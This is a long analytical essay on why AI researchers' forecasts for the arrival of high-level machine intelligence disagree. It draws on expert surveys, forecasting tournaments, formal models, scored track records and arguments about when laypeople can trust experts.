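Few respondents had thought at length about timing (7.6% in 2023). AI Impacts estimated that the whole survey, which also asked about tasks, occupations, risks and policy, took a median of 16 minutes. Many respondents must have come up with their dates on the spot, and they might have given different ones a week later.

The survey contains some direct evidence that respondents rushed. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones, 206 gave at least one set of answers in which a milestone became less likely as time passed, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, so they can't have widened the published range. But people who read a question carelessly will often give a possible answer that doesn't match what they believe, and no filter can detect those answers.

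Surveys could measure how much of the disagreement comes from instability, meaning that people give different answers each time they are asked, by putting the same question to the same researchers twice, a few weeks apart, before any news could change their minds. If *r* is the correlation between the logarithms of their two answers, then roughly 1 − *r* of the variance in those logarithms comes from instability. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that instability accounted for about 30% of the apparent disagreement.

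Zhang and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute waited much longer before repeating their surveys, so respondents may have changed their minds in the meantime, and neither study can separate such changes from unstable answers. The institute's panelists revised their forecasts in both directions, which could reflect unstable answers or sincere disagreement about what the news meant.

In 2023, the average HLMI date differed by about three months between people who had published at the two original conferences and people who had published only at the four added venues. This agreement doesn't show that individuals answer consistently, because random errors largely cancel in groups of that size.

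People who have thought more about advanced AI answer some questions differently, though the clearest evidence concerns risk. Among respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". Grace and colleagues point out that worry may have led people to think about the subject, rather than the other way round. The comparison also doesn't show whether further thought would lead people to give earlier or later dates.

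### Region, seniority and workplace

Forecasts differ most clearly by where researchers took their first degree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, reported that researchers from Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Researchers who had studied in Asia also gave significantly earlier dates than North Americans in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's combined.

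A 44-year gap between two groups of equal size would explain nearly a fifth of the variance in their answers, if opinion within each group varied as much as it did in 2023. The 11-year gap explains much less, about 6% if the two waits were 18 and 29 years, which would fit the overall forecast of 24. These comparisons don't prove that the regions have moved closer together, because one uses North America as its baseline and the other uses the rest of the world.

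The reason for the regional gap is unclear, but living in Asia doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classified people by where they lived in 2018, not where they had studied, and found that the dates given by residents of Asia did not differ significantly from those given by others. But their sample was small, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Seniority made no significant difference in 2023, whether Grace and colleagues measured it by citations or by years in the field. Both comparisons divided little more than 200 people into four groups, so again only a large effect would have been detectable. Still, the most experienced respondents seem to be just as divided as the others, so inexperience does not easily explain the spread.

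The 2018 survey gives the best estimate of how much all such characteristics can explain together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression to predict the logarithm of each person's date from their job, region, gender and conference. The sample was 157 experts, after seven people in jobs such as sales and journalism were excluded. These variables explained between 6% and 16% of the variance, depending on the milestone. These figures overstate the variables' explanatory power, because ten variables unrelated to the dates would be expected to explain about 6% by chance in a sample of that size.

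Only the conference respondents attended was consistently related to their predictions. Some had attended a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague, and the others had attended one of two general AI conferences in Stockholm. After adjusting for the other variables, the Prague group predicted a wait less than half as long as the others did for a single system able to do 99% of human tasks. People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to attend a conference about it, so attendance probably reflects respondents' existing opinions rather than shaping them.

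Workplaces attract people with particular opinions in the same way. This may help explain why academics doubted explosive growth more than frontier-company researchers did in the interviews by Field and colleagues. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics (including five doctoral students), and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The comparison therefore depends on about twenty people, and ten of the 25 came through the interviewers' own contacts and other participants' recommendations.

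Company staff may expect faster progress because they see better evidence. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models capable of AI research only internally, and a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, academics will increasingly base their forecasts on older or weaker systems. But company staff also have money and reputation at stake in rapid progress, and researchers who expected little from AI may never have applied for jobs at these companies. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and they didn't produce a set of dates that could be used to calculate how much of the spread in forecasts is due to where researchers work.

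### Whether current methods are enough

Region, seniority and workplace leave most of the variance in researchers' dates unexplained. The rest must come from researchers answering inconsistently, interpreting the questions differently, and disagreeing about AI itself. The surveys don't show how much each contributes, but they show that researchers disagree about facts that would change a forecast by decades.

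Researchers disagree even about what AI can already do. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do at the time. The median answer was 21.5%, but the answers covered the entire possible range. Researchers who start from such different estimates will reach different dates even if they expect the same rate of progress.

Many researchers doubt that today's methods can reach human level. In a survey for the 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

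In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be, according to Playtech. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough. AAAI asked about scaling and Cybernews about breakthroughs, so the fall from 76% to 52.4% is not evidence that researchers have gained confidence in current methods. Someone can believe that scaling alone will fail but that ordinary, gradual improvements will be enough.

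Disagreement about breakthroughs could by itself produce most of the observed range. Three researchers could agree that HLMI will take ten years of engineering once the right methods exist, and still give very different dates. The first thinks the methods already exist and answers 10 years. The second thinks a missing idea has a 5% chance of being found each year, which gives it even odds of being found within about 14 years, and answers 24. The third puts the yearly chance at 2%, which gives even odds within about 34 years, and answers 44. Nobody has a good way to measure the yearly chance of finding an idea that doesn't exist yet, so the second and third could both be reasonable given the same evidence.

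Scott Alexander gives two reasons why his 2034 date could be too early. Improvement might get harder near the top of the human range, where AI has fewer examples to learn from. AI might also need a real ability to keep learning, for which written notes are a poor substitute. A researcher convinced of either would forecast a later date.

### Whether AI can speed up its own development

If AI systems take over AI research, progress could accelerate, and a forecast based on the past pace would give too late a date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about a similar argument, that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

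That question concerns the period after HLMI, but the same feedback could begin earlier and make HLMI arrive sooner. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees described similar early steps, in which AI systems first help programmers, then handle parts of research projects and later carry out whole projects. The interviewees' predictions diverged at the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that diminishing returns or other constraints would prevent an intelligence explosion.

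Expecting AI to speed up research can make a forecast much shorter. Suppose three researchers agree that HLMI is 40 years away at today's pace of research. The first expects that pace to stay constant, so she answers 40 years. The second expects AI to double the pace every five years, so he answers about 14. The third also expects the doubling but thinks a shortage of computing power will stop it after five years, leaving research at twice today's pace, so she answers about 21.

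The third answer depends on how far extra research effort can replace computing power, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his forecast. He argues that nobody has observed what happens when research talent far exceeds computing power, so the feedback could die out or progress could become extremely fast.

In 2023, 60% of respondents said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said it had advanced faster in the first half. AI did not necessarily cause this acceleration, since more money, people and chips would have had the same effect. Whether those can keep growing is a separate dispute.

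### Physical and economic limits

AI companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate indefinitely, so a researcher who thinks progress depends mainly on that spending should expect progress to slow. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028 and counts it as one reason for a later date.

Researchers disagree about how much computing power matters. In the 2018 survey, 51.2% thought that unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of AI progress, and the rest expected a smaller effect or none. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs (measured on a logarithmic scale), work on training data, funding and better algorithms. On average, respondents rated cheaper computing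 the most important, but their answers about every input varied widely. Many answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues suspect came from misreading the question, so some of this disagreement, too, may be an effect of the survey.

Robotics could also delay HLMI, which includes physical tasks such as wiring a house and performing surgery. These tasks need robots that are both capable and cheap. A researcher who expects software to match people at all office work by 2035 might still not expect HLMI until 2060 because she doubts that robots will be cheap enough before then.

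### Formal models disagree as well

Even formal models, whose builders must state each assumption, give very different dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla at the research organisation Epoch AI, which compared models of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. The models' median dates ranged from 2052 to beyond 3000.

The biological-anchors model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when someone could afford it. Its date depends heavily on the first estimate. If affordable computing power grows tenfold every five years, a task that needs a million times more computing power than is affordable now is 30 years away, and one that needs a billion times more is 45 years away. Researchers can't estimate the requirement from biology to within a factor of a thousand, so the model can't predict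 the date to within 15 years.

A model based on whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, gave 2064. Two others gave dates after 2100. One of these uses "semi-informative priors", which means that it ignores the details of AI and asks how often ambitious research goals succeed after a given period of failure. In a bare version, the modeller chooses a probability *p* that the goal would be reached in the first year of trying. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

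P = m / (m + n + 1/p − 1).

The probability of success reaches 50% after *m* = *n* + 1/*p* − 1 more years, where *n* is the number of years already passed without success and *p* is the probability assigned to the first year. AI research began as a field in 1956, so *n* was 67 in 2023. A first-year probability of 1 in 50 puts the 50% date 116 years later, in 2139, while 1 in 300 puts it 366 years later, in 2389. The full model also includes growth in researchers and computing power, which brings the date forward, but the modeller's choice of first-year probability still has a large influence.

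The date beyond 3000 came from a model based on the number of insights that AI still needs. That model assumes ideas are the scarce resource, while the biological-anchors model assumes computing power is, so the two in effect reflect opposite sides of the dispute over current methods. The thousand-year gap therefore shows that making assumptions explicit doesn't produce agreement when the assumptions themselves are in dispute, though it doesn't show that modelling is hopeless.

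Most published forecasts based on judgment give earlier dates than these models do. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI was 2039 when checked in 2023 and 2031 when checked in 2025. Ajeya Cotra's own median was 2040, a dozen years earlier than the date from the biological-anchors model she built. Grace and colleagues suggest that people who forecast by judgment may reject the models' methods, use different inputs or give more weight to recent progress.

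### Whether argument brings people closer

If disagreement came mostly from haste or misreading, long, careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussion twice, although both projects focused on the risks of AI rather than its arrival date.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations, so participants had reason to change their own minds and to persuade others. The table gives their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

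| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

After months of debate, the groups had hardly converged, and they disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The exact ratio means little, because there were few AI experts and their answers varied widely, which made their interval wide. But the failure to converge is striking, because the participants were being paid to persuade one another.

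In 2023, the institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, and a concerned group of experts spent several weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. At the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or about one percentage point.

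The two groups were much closer on the arrival of powerful AI. Both gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Since the sceptics were almost as confident as the concerned group that such AI would be built, doubt about its arrival can't be the main reason they doubted catastrophe.

That agreement covers the rest of the century, so people who share it can still disagree about the decade. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 could both give a 90% chance by 2100. The collaboration therefore doesn't show whether several weeks of argument would bring their dates closer together.

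## What the disagreement says about the experts' accuracy

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can first arrive on only one date, if it arrives at all, so when researchers' predicted dates are decades apart, most of those dates must be far from the correct one. Grace and colleagues therefore count such disagreement among the signs that their own respondents are not accurate forecasters.

### How many respondents can be close

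In October 2023, the middle 70% of answers to the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 7 to 50 years. If we count an answer as close when it is within a factor of 1.5 of the true wait, the share of close answers is largest if HLMI takes about 20 years, the median answer. About a third of respondents would then be close, with answers from 13 to 30 years. If HLMI takes 50 years, only about a fifth would be close. Both shares assume that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.95 calculated earlier.

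The argument from contradiction implies that a respondent picked at random is probably a poor guide, but it doesn't show which respondents are wrong. Agreement would not have made them right either. If everyone had answered 20 years, they could all have been wrong by half a century.

But two forecasts with different median dates can both be compatible with the same outcome, because each spreads its probability over many years. The invented respondent from the first section gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. A colleague might give 2035, 2060 and 2110 for the same probabilities. If HLMI arrives in 2050, that is between the 10% and 90% dates in both forecasts, so neither is refuted, though the one that gave more probability to the years around 2050 deserves some credit.

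Confident forecasts conflict more sharply. Some of the 2023 respondents thought HLMI at least 90% likely within 15 years, while others gave it less than a 10% chance. Whether or not HLMI arrives by 2038, one of these groups will have given the actual outcome a chance of 10% or less. That would be only weak evidence against any one member's accuracy, because about a tenth of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen.

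### Armstrong and Sotala's database

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and their predictions have conflicted for most of that time. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. They reduced each of the 95 to a single median date and reported that experts contradicted each other considerably. Experts' predictions also looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had failed. In every group, the most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an "AI expert" at predicting dates.

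The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data didn't sort people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. The label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts because they had given reasons for some predictions and not for others. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding rests on an error.

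Armstrong then supplied a new comparison, which sorts people by what they do.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups seem to differ. AI researchers were twice as likely as the "others" to predict AI in 10 to 25 years, and half as likely to predict it more than 75 years away. This doesn't show that the researchers were more accurate. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both effects would make experts' published dates earlier, whether or not the experts knew more.

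The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then had failed, and predictions of later dates could not yet be tested. A forecast of "20 years" could be right in 2020 even though it was wrong in 1960.

In a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) still judged experts' predicted dates for AI unreliable. They noted that this fits earlier studies of expert competence, which don't depend on the faulty comparison. Psychologists have generally found that expert judgement is reliable when experts face similar cases repeatedly, quickly learn whether they were right, and work on something stable enough for past cases to resemble future ones. Weather forecasters meet these conditions, because they predict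 tomorrow's rain every day and see the result a day later.

Researchers who forecast HLMI are predicting an event that will happen at most once, in a field that changes every year, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Without feedback, bad forecasting methods can last as long as good ones, so we should expect disagreement to persist. Researchers do get regular feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a new training method will work, so they could be expert at predicting the next year of AI but have little skill at predicting when HLMI will arrive.

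### Why an average can do better than its members

The usual reply to the argument from contradiction is that a group's average can be accurate even when most of its members aren't. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own survey, citing James Surowiecki's work on crowds, though they leave open how informative their averages are.

An identity shows how this can happen. If *N* people make guesses gᵢ with an average of ḡ, and the true value is *T*, then

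(ḡ − T)² = (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − T)² − (1/N) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)².

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of the guesses. This follows from the same algebra as the split between disagreement and uncertainty, except that the true value replaces the date drawn at random.

Suppose three researchers guess that HLMI will take 10, 20 and 60 years, and it takes 25. Their errors are 15, 5 and 35 years, so their average squared error is (225 + 25 + 1,225)/3, or 491.7. Their average guess is 30 years, and the guesses lie 20, 10 and 30 years from it, which gives a variance of (400 + 100 + 900)/3, or 466.7. The difference is 25, the square of the average guess's five-year error. The average guess is as accurate as the best of the three because the guess that is too high partly offsets the two that are too low.

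The identity also makes the argument from contradiction more precise. Because a squared error can't be negative, the average squared error of the guesses is at least their variance. The 2023 answers had a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the logarithmic scale, so the respondents' typical error, measured as the square root of their average squared error, must be at least a factor of 2.6, whenever HLMI arrives. This figure includes the errors in careless answers.

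The identity subtracts the variance, but changing the guesses also changes the average squared error, so more disagreement doesn't necessarily make an average better. The true value in each row of this table is 25 years.

| Guesses (years) | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 32 | 30 | 27.7 | 2.7 | 25 |
| 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 491.7 | 466.7 | 25 |
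| 0, 20, 70 | 30 | 891.7 | 866.7 | 25 |
| 20, 30, 100 | 50 | 1,891.7 | 1,266.7 | 625 |

The first three groups disagree by very different amounts, but their averages are equally accurate. The last group disagrees most and has the least accurate average. A reader could not tell from the variance alone how accurate any of these averages was.

AI Impacts averages probabilities rather than years, but the identity also holds for probabilities if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. If one researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2045, another gives it 80%, and it does arrive by then, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average of their probabilities, 50%, has a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the two probabilities.

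The average of a group's forecasts will therefore always score at least as well as the group's members do on average. This would also be true if the members chose their probabilities by rolling dice, so it is not evidence that the group knows anything about HLMI.

### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging works by cancelling errors in opposite directions. If everyone makes the same mistake, there is nothing to cancel. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation ρ. The error of an average of *N* people then has a standard deviation of

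σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The next table uses a σ of 20 years and compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.3.

| People averaged | Error of the average, correlation 0 | Error of the average, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 6.3 years | 12.2 years |
| 100 | 2.0 years | 11.1 years |
| 1,714 | 0.5 years | 11.0 years |

If respondents' errors were independent, the average of the 1,714 answers to the HLMI question in 2023 could have been within about six months of the correct date. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the average's error would never fall below 11 years, however many people AI Impacts surveyed. An unlimited number of such respondents would be no more accurate than three or four people with independent errors.

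Survey responses can't reveal an error that everyone shares. In this example, each person's error has a shared part, with a standard deviation of 11 years, and a personal part, with a standard deviation of about 17 years. Only the personal parts would make the answers differ. If the shared part made every answer 15 years too late, the spread would stay the same. The disagreement among AI researchers therefore sets a minimum for their individual errors but doesn't show how far off their average is.

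The correlation of 0.3 is an invented figure, because no one can measure the true correlation before HLMI arrives. The true correlation is unlikely to be zero, because AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same products succeed or fail, and optimism may have drawn many of them into the field. Question wording also shifts their answers together. In 2023, the two question formats produced aggregate waits of 17 and 34 years, so at least one of these must be wrong by eight and a half years or more.

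### Forecasts that have come due

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the only way to detect an error the researchers share, and this is now possible for some of their shorter-range forecasts. In early 2023, an analyst scored the 2016 respondents' median forecasts for narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and playing the video game *Angry Birds*. The analyst used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who chose at random among 10%, 50% and 90%, the probabilities in the fixed-probabilities question, would score about 0.36.

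The 2016 respondents scored 0.21, slightly better than guessing. Their forecasts implied that AI would have reached nine of the milestones by the time of the analysis, and the analyst judged that it had reached ten. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. As a group, then, they had no strong bias towards early or late dates.

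These scores depend on debatable judgements about what AI had done. If the analyst had also counted AI as able to write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, the respondents' score would have risen to 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. Respondents had also estimated when tasks would be feasible, while the analyst could check only what developers had publicly done. They had thought it 90% likely that AI could beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* by then, and they may have been right, but apparently no leading lab had seriously tried.

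The 2022 respondents seem to have done worse on some of the same tasks. Their median forecasts were still years away for several things ChatGPT could arguably do when it came out a few months later. So the good result for 2016 may have been partly luck.

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In the April and May 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When the round opened on 20 April, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6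 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and LEAP panelist, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, but superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

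Some of the forecasts were far too low, including his own. In 2025, he predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

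Forecasts about the economy were closer to what happened. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue.

Todd thinks the forecasts were slow partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can climb. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it rises from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%. Other panelists could easily have made the same mistakes, and averaging their answers would not have removed these shared errors.

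Todd's comparison is useful but not conclusive. He took part in the panel whose forecasts he was judging, and he chose which results to discuss. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test the same few leading models, so a single year of unexpectedly fast progress would make forecasts for all of them look too slow. Experts also did not beat superforecasters every time. On the METR question, the superforecasters' median was slightly higher and so slightly closer to the outcome.

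Some forecasts were nearly right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents to another survey had a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd had expected a lower FrontierMath score than these respondents, even though his forecast was for a full year later. So the LEAP forecasts that put progress too late don't show that every group of forecasters tends to underestimate the speed of AI progress.

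### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

These forecasts covered periods of a few months to about seven years, while the forecast in the December 2024 survey was a 50% chance of HLMI within 18 years. If experts have underestimated the pace of AI over 18 months, their date for HLMI may also be too late, depending on why they were wrong.

If AI is progressing 1.5 times as fast as the December 2024 respondents assumed, and HLMI needs only more of the same progress, their 18-year wait shrinks to 12 years, which moves the date from 2042 to about 2036. But if the last obstacle is cheap, capable robots, and the fast progress is confined to software, the respondents could have been badly wrong about every benchmark and still right about 2042. The recent results fit both cases equally well.

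The answers to short-range questions mostly depend on whether a trend continues for another year or two. The arrival date of HLMI depends more on whether something eventually stops the trend, such as a missing idea or a shortage of chips. Two forecasters who agree about every benchmark until 2028 can earn identical scores and still disagree by 40 years about HLMI, because one expects such an obstacle in the 2030s.

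One long-range forecast may already have failed. Todd reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey had AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Formal validation could take several years, but if the solution holds, the median estimate was about 28 years too late.

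This is a striking miss, but the test could reveal errors in only one direction. A 2024 forecast for an event 30 years away can be proven wrong within two years only if the event comes early. If another milestone that respondents expected in 2054 takes until 2100, nobody will know for decades. Armstrong and Sotala's database had the opposite problem, because the only predictions that had come due by 2012 were those that were too early.

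We won't learn much about forecasters' accuracy from the early part of the HLMI forecast either. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2023 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, a forecaster who said 1% will have given the actual outcome a probability of 99%, which is only 1.1 times the 90% given by a forecaster who said 10%. That difference is far too small to show which of them understands AI better.

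### Whether anyone is an expert on this question

Holden Karnofsky, whose own median year for transformative AI was 2060, has argued that there is no established field of expertise on when such AI will arrive. If he is right, the surveys show disagreement among people whose expertise is in other subjects, not among experts on timing.

The claim describes the institutions well. An established field has methods that its members accept and past predictions to test those methods against. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that there are no established methods for making these forecasts well, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the field lacks both resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against and independent validation of its most influential models.

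The best reply is that people can have relevant knowledge before anyone has organised it into a field. Specialists do study parts of the question, such as the price of chips, companies' investment and how much AI improves with more computing power. RAND's researchers think trends in these inputs have predictive value. Relevant knowledge should also make forecasts more accurate, and in Todd's comparison AI experts came closer than superforecasters or the public. If their knowledge didn't help, that result would be hard to explain except by luck or by experts' greater optimism in a period when optimists were right.

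In her defence of the survey, Grace adds that nobody can avoid guessing about the future of AI. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed up its development is acting on a guess about what it will do. She argues that when no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. But she also says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

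This reply answers the strongest reading of Karnofsky's claim, which is that nobody's opinion is worth more than anybody else's. It doesn't show that anyone can combine what different experts know into a date. An engineer may know how fast chips are improving, and an economist how much companies can afford to spend, but neither knows how many ideas AI still lacks. AI researchers are probably the best judges of that, but their forecasts differ by decades.

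Repeated panels such as LEAP could gradually give forecasters the feedback they have lacked. Many of LEAP's questions concern 2030, so within about four years it will be clear whether AI experts' apparent lead over superforecasters lasts beyond 18 months. If the lead disappears, Karnofsky's claim will look stronger. If it lasts five years, there will be better reason to trust experts about the early 2030s, but still little direct evidence about their forecasts for dates like 2042.

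## What a reader should believe when the experts disagree

People who aren't AI researchers still need some view about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, if only to choose a career or decide how far ahead to plan. The easiest way to get one is to find an expert who sounds convincing and adopt that expert's date. The main argument against doing so has three premises:

1. A reader can't tell which of the experts are right.
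2. No group of experts has important evidence that the others lack.
3. Confidence in one group's date requires a reason to trust that group more than the others.

If all three are true, the reader has no such reason and should spread probability over dates about as widely as the experts' averaged forecast does. In October 2023, that forecast gave HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A reader who matched its width would give HLMI about a 20% chance of arriving before 2031 and the same chance of arriving after 2110 or never.

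### Whether a reader can pick out the right experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. Unlike a specialist, a layperson doesn't know enough about the subject to check the experts' claims directly and has to rely on indirect signs. Goldman discusses five: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

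A layperson can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill in debating. On HLMI, people who think current methods are enough and people who think an idea is missing have both replied to each other's objections.

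Credentials don't help much in choosing between forecasts. Everyone AI Impacts surveyed had published at a leading venue, and in 2023 seniority made no significant difference to the dates they gave. A reader who trusted only the most cited researchers would still find a wide range of answers.

Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with a study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Staff at AI companies have a similar financial interest in rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their predictions of early dates somewhat. But Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its results to attract funding. Comparing one AI researcher with another would not reveal a bias they share.

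Counting experts works only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to predict HLMI by 2043 if it is really coming by then as she is if it isn't. Her prediction should double a reader's odds. The effect of a second expert's agreement depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first predicts HLMI, and it comes) / P(second agrees | first predicts HLMI, and it doesn't).

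If the second expert is equally reliable and works independently, the ratio is 2 and the odds double again. If he follows his colleague 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand disciples add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's case is not true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Who is right matters little for HLMI. AI researchers don't all just repeat one leader's views, but they aren't fully independent either, so the larger camp deserves some extra weight, though less than it would get from a simple count.

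Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best guide. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A layperson who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning how they make them. Nobody can check a predicted date for HLMI until HLMI arrives, so a reader has to judge forecasters by their shorter-range forecasts instead.

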